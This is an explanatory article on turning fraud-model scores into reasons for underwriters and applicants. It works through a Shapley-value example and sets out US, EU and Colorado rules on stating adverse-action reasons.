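# Explaining a fraud score to underwriters: what the reasons should contain

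## Fraud scores, feature attributions and the staff who read them

A fraud score is a number from a statistical model that ranks how likely an application or a payment is to be fraudulent. Banks, lenders, insurers and online merchants use these scores because they receive more applications and payments than people could review. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million card transactions a day. Doubtful cases still go to a person, who may be an underwriter deciding whether to grant a loan or an insurance policy, or a fraud analyst deciding whether a flagged case is fraud. These staff have to act on the output of a model they did not build.

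A fraud score alone is a poor basis for judging a case. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) worked with fraud experts at the Dutch insurer Achmea who received only a score for a sick-leave policy. The experts had to investigate by hand, however high the score was. Reading the model would not have helped, because it combined 100 random forests of 500 decision trees each.

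The usual way to explain a fraud score is with a short list of the features that raised it. A feature is one input to the model, such as the age of a bank account. An attribution is the share of a particular score that a method assigns to one feature. A model analyst turns the attributions into reasons that a colleague can read. How useful those reasons are depends partly on the method and partly on what the colleague understands by "reason".

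### From the application form to the review queue

The following loan application is invented, numbers included. Someone applies online and enters a phone number, a bank account and an income. The lender's software checks these entries against other records and calculates features from them. Three turn out to matter:

- A: the phone number appears on four other applications in the past 30 days.
- B: the bank account is nine days old.
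- C: the stated income is higher than the payroll deposits on record.

Real models use far more inputs. *FairGBM* (2022), a paper on fairness in machine learning, describes 67 features for detecting fraudulent account openings at a large European bank. Most are aggregates, such as the number of applications in the last hour. The card model that Mestre and colleagues describe uses 87 features, including the distance between a transaction and the cardholder's home region. Many of these quantities do not appear on a form. An applicant does not know how many other people applied from her postcode this month, and an underwriter could not work it out from the form alone.

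The model combines the features into a score, here 720 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. This lender automatically approves applications below 600 and declines those above 800. A person reviews applications that score from 600 to 800, a range called the review band.

Commercial services work in much the same way. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or more means high risk, and Stripe blocks such payments by default. Scores from 65 to 74 mean elevated risk; these payments go through by default, though merchants on some plans can send them to manual review. MaxMind, which sells fraud scores to online businesses, gives an example in *Set thresholds for risk scores* of accepting transactions that score 5 or lower, rejecting those that score 50 or higher and reviewing the rest. By MaxMind's figures, about 9% of transactions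 score 5 or more and about 3% score 50 or more, so roughly 6% would go to manual review. MaxMind advises customers to set thresholds by weighing the cost of fraud against the cost of manual review and of turning away good business.

So the band is a business choice, and a 720 reaches a person because the lender set the limits at 600 and 800. Deng (2026) argues in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that ranking cases by score does not by itself justify approving or blocking any of them. The outcomes that would justify those decisions arrive late, through investigations and disputed payments, and fraud may have changed in the meantime. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, the same past records are compatible with current automatic decisions being all correct or all wrong. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud,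 Waste, and Abuse* (2026), which deals with billing by healthcare providers, adds that a score can rank a case without showing whether anyone can act on it.

In the hypothetical case, the reviewer now opens the file. She can look up the four other applications, ask for a bank statement or call the applicant. She then approves the application, declines it or passes it on.

### Why 720 is not a 72% chance of fraud

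AWS's *Model scores*, the documentation for Amazon's Fraud Detector, maps scores to false positive rates, the share of genuine cases that a threshold would wrongly flag. A threshold of 700 corresponds to an estimated 7% and one of 775 to 5%, so about 6 or 7% of genuine cases would score 720 or higher. That rate describes genuine customers in general, and the chance that a particular customer is a fraudster does not follow from it. On this scale, as on many others, a score of 720 out of 1,000 does not mean a 72% chance of fraud.

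Amazon closed the service to new customers in November 2025, but its scale is a good illustration. Other vendors do publish percentages. In MaxMind's *Overall risk score*, for example, a score of 20 means a 20% chance of fraud. An underwriter cannot identify the kind of scale from the number alone, so somebody has to tell her.

To get from a false positive rate to a chance of fraud, one needs the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. Write *r* for the base rate, *t* for the share of frauds that the model flags and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

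$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{r\,t}{r\,t+(1-r)\,f}$$

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) gives realistic values for the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate. In its data on online account openings at a large bank, between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. A model trained on the original data caught 75.4% of the frauds at a false positive rate of 5%, a limit that banks commonly set to avoid driving customers away. If 1% of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, this model flags about 75 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 genuine applications, so only about 13% of the 570 flagged applicants are fraudsters. The share is probably lower still inside a review band, because the clearest frauds score above the band and never reach the reviewer.

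Because fraud is rare, accuracy is also a useless figure to quote to staff. As *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, a classifier that labels every application genuine is almost 99% accurate when 1% are fraudulent.

Vendors' own figures can be similar. On a page it has since deprecated, Stripe estimated that 10 to 30% of the card charges its fraud tools flagged were fraudulent, depending on how cautiously the customer set the tools. But most flagged cases can be fraudulent even when fraud is rare. Mestre and colleagues report that 71% of the transactions their bank's model flags are fraudulent, although only about 0.08% of all transactions are. If the test data had the same fraud rate as live traffic, that implies a false positive rate of around 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower than the 5% in the account-opening example. The share of flagged cases that are fraudulent depends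 on the model and the threshold, so a reviewer needs the figure for her own queue.

Even that figure is uncertain, because some of the cases Achmea recorded as genuine were presumably frauds that nobody caught. The company had labelled 129 of around 40,000 policies as fraudulent, or 0.3%, but estimated that as much as 5% of its insurance was fraudulent. Lenders also have the opposite problem, because they rarely learn whether an applicant they refused was honest.

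### Who reads the explanation

If most of the people in a queue are genuine, much of a reviewer's job is clearing them, and a list of reasons for suspicion helps with only part of the job.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, describe what fraud analysts see at one online retailer. Payments inside the review band appear on a screen with details such as the shipping address and the billing email. For their experiment, the researchers added the six features that contributed most to the score. They replaced the internal feature names with plain descriptions, converted seconds into days, and coloured contributions red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The green contributions help analysts clear people who were wrongly flagged. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, sensibly propose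 that any such display should contain enough for the analyst to decide whether the system flagged the transaction correctly.

An underwriter reads the same list to decide whether to lend. For example, a fraud analyst who learns that the applicant is partly self-employed may dismiss feature C, the gap between income and payroll deposits, as innocent. The underwriter cannot dismiss it so easily, because income affects repayment whether or not anyone lied.

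The customer wants to know what happened and whether it rests on a mistake, such as a phone number that belonged to somebody else until last month. Customer service staff usually relay the explanation, so they need a short account without technical terms. The law determines how much the lender must disclose. An auditor has to reconstruct a single decision from the records months later, so the lender must keep the inputs, the model version and the attributions as they stood on the day of the decision.

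Mestre and colleagues tried to quantify these differences by rating explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. SHAP, a family of attribution methods used in the worked example below, gets 5 for fidelity to the model and 3 for comprehensibility. Counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed the decision, get 5 for comprehensibility and 2 for auditability. The researchers based these ratings on their reading of the literature and did not test them on analysts or customers. Their conclusion that no one method suits every reader is still plausible.

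### One score or all scores

All of these readers are dealing with a particular case, but model developers often work with a ranking of features by their importance across all cases. A feature's overall rank can differ greatly from its importance in one case. Account age might rank twentieth across all of a lender's applications, because few applicants have a new account, and still produce a third of the rise in one applicant's score. A reviewer who saw only the overall ranking would check the wrong features.

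Collaris and colleagues found at Achmea that the model had several "strategies" for detecting fraud, and that averages over all policies hid them. Conversely, an expert who sees the explanation of one case may wrongly assume that the model behaves that way in general.

The distinction also affects how to read tests of explanation methods. Psychoula and colleagues took the top ten features across all transactions from a logistic regression and treated them as the ground truth for explanations of a single card transaction. Seven of the top ten features from LIME, the other widely used attribution method, matched that list, as did eight of the ten from SHAP. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an accurate explanation of an unusual transaction ought to differ from the overall ranking.

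*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a model's score for one case without using the model's internals. Software makes many altered copies of the application (the fraud experiment at the online retailer used 5,000 per case) and runs each through the model to get a score. It then fits a simple model to these scores, typically a weighted sum of a handful of features, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application. The feature weights in the sum are the attributions. They describe the model's behaviour near this one case and may be quite wrong further away. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no simple sum will fit well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

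### The Shapley value, step by step

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which calculates attributions as Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. SHAP compares a case with a reference group, whose average score is the reference score, and the choice of group affects every attribution. The invented application scored 720 and the reference score is 120, so SHAP divides the 600-point difference among A, B and C.

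For this, the analyst needs the score with only some of the features "present". To get the score with only A present, the software holds the phone count at four, fills in the other features from cases in the reference group, and averages the resulting scores. The eight results are:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 120 |
| A | 320 |
| B | 220 |
| C | 170 |
| A and B | 620 |
| A and C | 400 |
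| B and C | 290 |
| A, B and C | 720 |

A alone adds 200 points to the reference score and B alone adds 100, but together they add 500. The model scores a much-used phone number combined with a brand-new account far higher than either alone. If the analyst adds the features one at a time, the order determines which feature is credited with the extra 200 points. A adds 200 when it comes first and 400 when it comes right after B.

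The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features that excludes feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only the features in *S* present. The bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

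Three features allow six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 200 | 320 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 430 | 100 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 230 | 320 | 50 |
| C, B, A | 430 | 120 | 50 |
| Sum | 1,890 | 1,260 | 450 |
| Sum divided by 6 | **315** | **210** | **75** |

The first row runs as follows: A takes the score from 120 to 320, B takes it on to 620, and C takes it to 720. The formula gives the same results without listing the orders. For A the weights are 1/3 for joining no other feature, 1/6 each for joining B or C alone, and 1/3 for joining both:

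$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(200)+\tfrac16(400)+\tfrac16(230)+\tfrac13(430)=315$$

The attributions 315, 210 and 75 sum to 600, which is the final score minus the reference score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get an attribution of zero, and that a feature's attribution not fall when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. They prove that the Shapley value is the only method that meets all three requirements among those that explain a score as a sum of feature effects.

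The units are points on the lender's scale. A contributed 315 of the 600 points, a little over half of the rise. This does not mean a 31.5% chance of fraud, just as a score of 720 does not mean a 72% chance.

Eight scores are easy to calculate, but the 87 features of the card model would give about 10<sup>26</sup> combinations, so software has to take samples or use the model's structure. Mestre and colleagues estimate that a version for decision trees takes under 50 milliseconds. When Psychoula and colleagues explained a random forest without using its internal structure, one explanation took about 23 seconds with 600 reference cases and more than three and a half minutes with 4,000.

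### Cause, evidence and reason

Suppose the model analyst writes "phone number used on four other applications" beside the score and labels it a reason. "Reason" can mean a cause of the score, evidence of fraud, or grounds for the decision. The attribution of 315 supports only the claim about the score.

A correctly identifies the phone count as a cause of the score, because the count raised the score relative to the reference group. This is true even if the count is wrong. If the lender's software had mixed up two phone numbers, the false match would still have raised the score, and the SHAP value would still have been 315 points.

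Evidence of fraud comes from what happened outside the model. Four other applications from one number could come from a fraud ring, a large household or an adviser who fills in forms for clients, and the reviewer finds out which by looking at the applications. C needs particular care because, if the payroll records come from the same nine-day-old account, there may not have been a payday yet, and C then mostly repeats B. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms vet merchants, warns that "missing evidence is not automatically fraud", and that an AI-generated explanation adds no new source evidence. Attributions don't add any either, so a reviewer who counts the 720 as one warning sign and A, B and C as three more has counted the same information twice.

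Readers easily mistake the correlations a model finds for causes. The five fraud experts who tried the explanation displays at Achmea made this mistake about the listed features, and they kept trusting the explanations even when the researchers encouraged them to doubt them.

The reason for a decision is whatever the lender relied on. If an underwriter refuses a loan only because the fraud score was 720, the explanation should include the features behind the score. Suppose instead that she calls the applicant, confirms that the phone number belongs to a family of five, and refuses the loan because he cannot prove his identity. The reason is then the failed identity check, and a letter citing the phone number would be false. This matters even more where the law requires lenders to state their reasons accurately.

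## What credit law requires of a stated reason

In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending that Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and its official commentary.

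These rules protect the applicant and do not cover what a lender shows its own staff, but they still affect an underwriter's work. The reasons on her screen may end up in the applicant's letter, and when she makes the decision herself, the letter has to describe what she considered.

### What the letter must contain

Lenders call the letter an adverse action notice. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, which is one that contains all the information the lender normally considers.

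Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or policies, or say only that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. Everyone a scoring system turns down has missed the qualifying score, so saying this gives the applicant nothing to check or correct. A letter that gave only a number, such as 720, would also leave the applicant with nothing to check or correct.

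The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the refusal rests on a scoring system, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. A model analyst therefore cannot add a sensible-sounding reason that the model never used, such as a short employment history, or drop a principal reason because it looks odd. In the CFPB's example, the lender has to disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was an actual reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

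The lender does not have to explain the connection. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. For feature B in the invented application, "age of bank account" would be enough, with no mention of nine days. But a reviewer needs the value and something to compare it with before she can decide whether to ask for a bank statement. A list of reasons can therefore meet the legal minimum for the applicant's letter and still give the reviewer far too little information.

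Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Four is enough for a model with three features, but a model with 87, like the European bank's card model, could spread a score over so many small contributions that the top four explain less than half of it. Neither the regulation nor the commentary defines how large a contribution must be to count as "principal". Overlapping features also complicate the choice of reasons. If C, the income gap, mostly repeats B, the new account, listing both would use two of the four reasons for mostly the same fact.

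### Choosing reasons from a score

The CFPB does not require a particular method for picking the principal reasons, but it describes two that it accepts. Both assume a scoring system that awards points separately for each factor, with more points being better. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average.

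The average may come from all applicants or only from those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and this choice can change which reasons the letter lists. Suppose most applicants have held their bank accounts for years, but people who barely pass tend to have new ones. A nine-day-old account stands out among all applicants but may not among those who barely passed, in which case another factor, such as existing debt, takes its place. The CFPB accepts either result. A refused applicant wants to know what separated her from those who got the loan, and the comparison with people who barely passed probably shows that better.

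A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these. SHAP and LIME would have to qualify on that basis, which is hard to judge when factors interact. In the invented model, 200 points arise only when a much-used phone number and a new account occur together, so neither factor has a complete score of its own to compare with an average. SHAP divides those points by a defensible convention, but the commentary contains no test of whether the result is similar enough. An analyst who uses applicants who just passed as the reference group at least makes the same comparison as one of the accepted methods.

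### When a person makes the final decision

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with a person's judgment. The source of the reasons depends on how the application failed:

| What happened | What the reasons must describe |
|---|---|
| The lender refused the application because of its score | Factors the system scored |
| The application passed the scoring stage, and a person then refused it | Factors the person reviewed, even if the system had scored them too |
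| The score fell into a "gray band", and a person then refused the application | Factors from both the score and the person's review |
| One negative fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal | That specific fact |

The gray band is another name for the review band. Its rule affects the applicant whose phone number belonged to a family of five, and whom the underwriter refused over a failed identity check. If the fraud score is part of the lender's credit evaluation system, a letter that cited only the identity check may be incomplete, because the commentary calls for reasons from the score as well.

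The commentary doesn't address a scored factor that a person has since cleared. The lender could cite the age of the bank account along with the identity check, since the new account also raised the score and nobody found an innocent explanation for it. A cautious lawyer might object that the phone count had the largest attribution and that the lender may not omit a principal reason. It is unclear whether that objection would succeed.

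The lender needs a record of what drove the fraud score and how the reviewer reached her decision. The attributions supply the first, but the reviewer has to note what she looked at and what she concluded from it. If she writes only "declined, high score", the lender cannot accurately state her reasons, and it may look as if she had none of her own.

When a reviewer phones an applicant to ask for a bank statement and never receives it, the lender must write to the applicant within the 30-day period. If the lender lacks enough information to decide, it may refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice listing what is missing. But if it already had enough information to decide, it may not give incompleteness as the reason, even to avoid telling the applicant that the reviewer was suspicious.

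### Key factors in a credit score

A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), governs the use of reports from credit bureaus and similar companies. If a lender refuses credit at least partly because of such a report, and it used a credit score, the lender must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender lists up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries other companies have made about the applicant.

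The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) quotes the statute, which defines key factors as the reasons that lowered "the credit score of the particular individual", in order of their effect on that score. This definition nearly describes a ranked list of attributions for one case. A ranking of the features that matter most across all customers would not meet it. Regulation B's commentary, by contrast, sets no order for principal reasons.

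The FCRA also covers more kinds of businesses than ECOA, whose notice rules apply only to creditors. Insurers, landlords and employers must send FCRA notices when they act against someone because of a consumer report. An insurance underwriter may therefore have to deal with key factors without having to write a statement of principal reasons.

Under ECOA, the reasons a lender states must be the principal reasons for the refusal. Listing the key factors behind an applicant's credit score does not satisfy this, because the lender may have refused her for something else. Her score might be low mainly because she has used most of her credit limits, while the lender turned her down over a bank account that the credit bureau had no record of. Telling her that the lender obtained a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused her because the report showed overdue debts, the notice has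 to name the overdue debts.

### The CFPB's two circulars on complex models

Regulation B's notice rules are much older than today's fraud models. The CFPB issued two circulars to address this gap. They were policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer financial law.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence.

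In an endnote, the CFPB discussed post-hoc explanation methods, which analyse a model after its developers have built it. SHAP and LIME are both used this way. The agency called such explanations approximations and wrote that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is a fair concern about LIME, because the simple sum it uses to approximate the model may fit badly. SHAP attributions add up to the correct total, but that doesn't show that the points are divided correctly among the inputs.

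The circular also drew on court decisions and a Senate report to explain why the duty exists. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can learn what to improve and correct mistakes. With a fraud score, correcting mistakes may well be the most valuable of these benefits. An applicant whose phone number belonged to somebody else until last month can point this out only if the notice mentions the phone number.

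Circular 2023-03 covers the CFPB's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest box if that box does not describe its real reason. It must change the form or write the real reason under "other". For example, if a lender refused an applicant because its model counted her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought of the profession as a sign of future income.

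The CFPB also said that if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the notice might have to name the type of business or the goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

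For Feature C, the model scored a gap between the applicant's stated income and the payroll deposits, so ticking "unable to verify income" on the checklist could mislead the applicant. "Stated income higher than payroll deposits on record" would tell the applicant what to look at.

### What still binds lenders

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal had a limited effect because the CFPB had described its circulars as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and much of the text in these two came from rules that remain in force.

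| Position in the circulars | Basis since the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones | Regulation B |
| Missing a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason | Regulation B |
| Reasons must describe factors actually considered or scored | Official commentary |
| The closest box on a form is not enough if it is inaccurate | Official commentary on the sample forms |
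| A complex model is no excuse | No separate text, but the notice rules have no exception for complex models |
| Lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | No separate text, but a wrong explanation still leads to an inaccurate notice |
| "Insufficient projected income" is probably too vague when the reason was a profession | None; it was the CFPB's reading of the word "specific" |

The commentary matters because ECOA protects lenders that follow the official interpretations in good faith. Besides the CFPB, state attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission have roles in enforcing federal consumer financial law, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves. The 2025 withdrawal removed only a published account of how strictly the CFPB would read the rules. A lender that treats it as permission to send vaguer letters risks a case from anyone else who can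 bring one. States can also add duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes that law's requirement to show customers all the data AI used to refuse them.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but its notice rules, in section 1002.9 and the accompanying commentary, did not. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending criterion could be unlawful because it fell harder on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and set new conditions for special credit programmes. In the revised commentary on those programmes, the CFPB repeated that a lender must notify applicants who do not qualify.

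Under that rule, neutral criteria remain unlawful where a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disfavour people. The CFPB also observed in the rule that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that unequal treatment could occur where a lender uses a score "in conjunction with individual discretion", as happens in a review band. A written record of why a reviewer cleared one applicant and refused another with a similar score can therefore help show whether the two were treated equally, as well as support the letter.

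### Model risk guidance for banks

Bank supervisors, by contrast, treat the same models as a source of losses and bad decisions. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's new letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

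The agencies wrote that "effective model use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations". Substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so users benefit from knowing the limitations and passing them on, monitoring how the model performs, and adding other information to its output. The agencies also warned that a sound model with accurate outputs can be high-risk if people misuse it, and that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty.

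An underwriter who treats a fraud score as a measure of the applicant's ability to repay makes this mistake. An underwriter who reads 720 as a 72% chance of fraud makes it too, to a lesser degree. A list of attributions would not correct either error. Both underwriters need to see, beside the score, a plain statement of what it measures and where it is unreliable. This information is about the model in general and cannot come from SHAP or LIME.

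SR 26-2 has several limits of its own:

- It is mainly meant for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.
- It covers statistical and other quantitative models and excludes fixed rules. A rule that declines every application whose phone number appears on five others would fall outside it. Under Regulation B, a lender that refused credit because of such a rule would still have to name that factor.
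- It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to write its reasons has to rely on its own governance for that step.

The guidance is also not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors may act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. An inaccurate adverse action notice violates Regulation B whether or not the bank followed SR 26-2.

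For banks that buy their fraud scores, the section on vendors may be the most useful. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that the model suits its purpose. A bank that receives a score and three reason codes, and knows nothing about how the vendor chose the codes, would fall well short of that and would struggle to defend those reasons in a notice.

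*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It allows banks to classify uses of AI partly by how much human oversight each use has.

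### The right to an explanation in Europe

European Union law regulates the automated processing of personal data, whereas ECOA requires reasons when a lender refuses credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

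After a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, these articles may apply even when a lender's staff make the final decision. In that case, SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied an applicant's score to a lender, which then refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its general method of calculating scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

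The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually did not have the information.

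The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that an outside company produced to predict repayment, so it does not settle how a lender's own fraud queue should be treated. Its reasoning could still apply to a queue in which reviewers refuse nearly everyone with a high score. Records of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the model would help a lender argue that its staff make the decisions.

In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" involves. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent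 changes in her personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation more than a list of attributions. An applicant who reads "The phone number contributed 315 points" learns the size of an effect, but not whether the lender would have approved her with a different phone number. A US notice could satisfy Regulation B without including this. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

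The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in October 2023, goes further for consumer loans. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer may ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment used automated processing. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for credit scoring.

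The word "involves" means the directive applies even when an underwriter made the decision with a score in front of her, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only solely automated ones. The underwriter or a colleague then has to be able to explain what the score contributed. The directive required member states to pass national laws by November 20, 2025, and to apply them from November 20, 2026. Because it takes effect through those laws, the exact wording of a consumer's right depends on the country where she applies.

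## How the rules differ when the suspicion is fraud

Regulation B contains no general exception for fraud. A US lender that refuses a loan application because of a fraud score has to give its principal reasons, just as it would if the applicant earned too little. It usually doesn't have to give reasons when it blocks a card payment over the same suspicion. Newer laws in Colorado and the European Union make exceptions for fraud detection, and laws against money laundering limit what a lender may tell a customer it suspects.

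### A refused payment and a refused loan

Regulation B's definition of adverse action excludes most refusals to authorise a transaction at the point of sale. The official commentary's examples include refusals because the issuer has the card on record as stolen, the purchase would exceed the credit limit, or heavy use of the card in a short time suggests fraud. The exclusion is sensible because a cardholder at a till wants the payment to go through, and a letter up to 30 days later would hardly help.

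The exclusion is narrow. If a fraud analyst blocks a payment and then closes the card account, the closure is adverse action and the cardholder is entitled to reasons. A lender that denies a loan application also owes the applicant a notice, even if it did so because it suspected a fake identity rather than doubted that the applicant would repay.

| What the lender does because it suspects fraud | Adverse action under Regulation B? |
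|---|---|
| Refuses one card payment | Usually not |
| Closes the card account | Yes |
| Refuses a loan because of a fraud score | Yes |
| Refuses a loan because of a failed identity check | Yes, unless the law barred it from lending |
| Refuses to open a checking account with no credit attached | No, though the Fair Credit Reporting Act may require a notice |

Regulation B also excludes refusals where the law prohibits the lender from granting the credit. Federal rules require banks to have procedures for customers whose identity they cannot establish, including when not to open an account, so a bank could argue that refusing an applicant who fails the identity check falls under this exclusion. It could not make the same argument about the fraud score, because no law forbids lending to someone who scored 720.

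The checklist on the CFPB's main sample form has boxes for being unable to verify employment, income or residence, but none for identity or suspected fraud, so the lender has to write those reasons under "other". "Unable to verify identity" is specific, and the lender can use it if it is true, but "Did not meet our fraud standards" looks too much like a reference to internal standards, which is insufficient under Regulation B.

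Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a provider that refuses a payment order must tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal, unless another law prohibits this. The UK has similar rules.

### Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention

Colorado's law depends more on how the technology is used. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in fields that include lending, insurance, housing and employment. It covers automated systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome.

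If such a system contributes to refusing someone a loan, the lender must send a notice within 30 days. It has to contain:

- a plain description of the decision and of the part the system played in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of the customer's rights to correct wrong data and to ask for a human review.

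The statute thus requires lenders to disclose the kinds and origins of the data, which is a narrower duty than the one Crosman described, to show customers all the data. A lender that sends a federal adverse action notice does not need to send a second letter if the notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. An ordinary Regulation B letter does not mention a model, so the lender would probably have to add a few sentences.

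The statute makes two separate concessions for fraud prevention. Its definition of a covered decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". Because "including" introduces examples, the exclusion probably also covers a fraud model that no law requires.

The other concession is that nobody has to give a customer information that federal law prohibits them from giving, or that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of fraud prevention and similar programmes "required by law". That phrase seems to apply to all the programmes listed, so a lender's voluntary fraud model may not qualify. However, the federal Red Flags Rule does require many lenders to run a programme against identity theft.

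Lenders can also withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the customer that they have withheld something, which the provision on fraud controls does not require.

Insurers are mostly outside these rules. Those subject to Colorado's existing statute on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, so an insurance underwriter in Colorado may work under quite different rules from a loan underwriter there.

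### What counts as a human review

After an adverse outcome, the customer can ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of inputs, and the principal factors that produced the output. She must consider relevant, available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Source code, model weights and other trade secrets can stay private.

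This comes closer to requiring an explanation for staff than anything in Regulation B. A ranked list of attributions could show the principal factors, but it would meet only part of the definition because it contains no primary evidence, such as the four other applications behind feature A.

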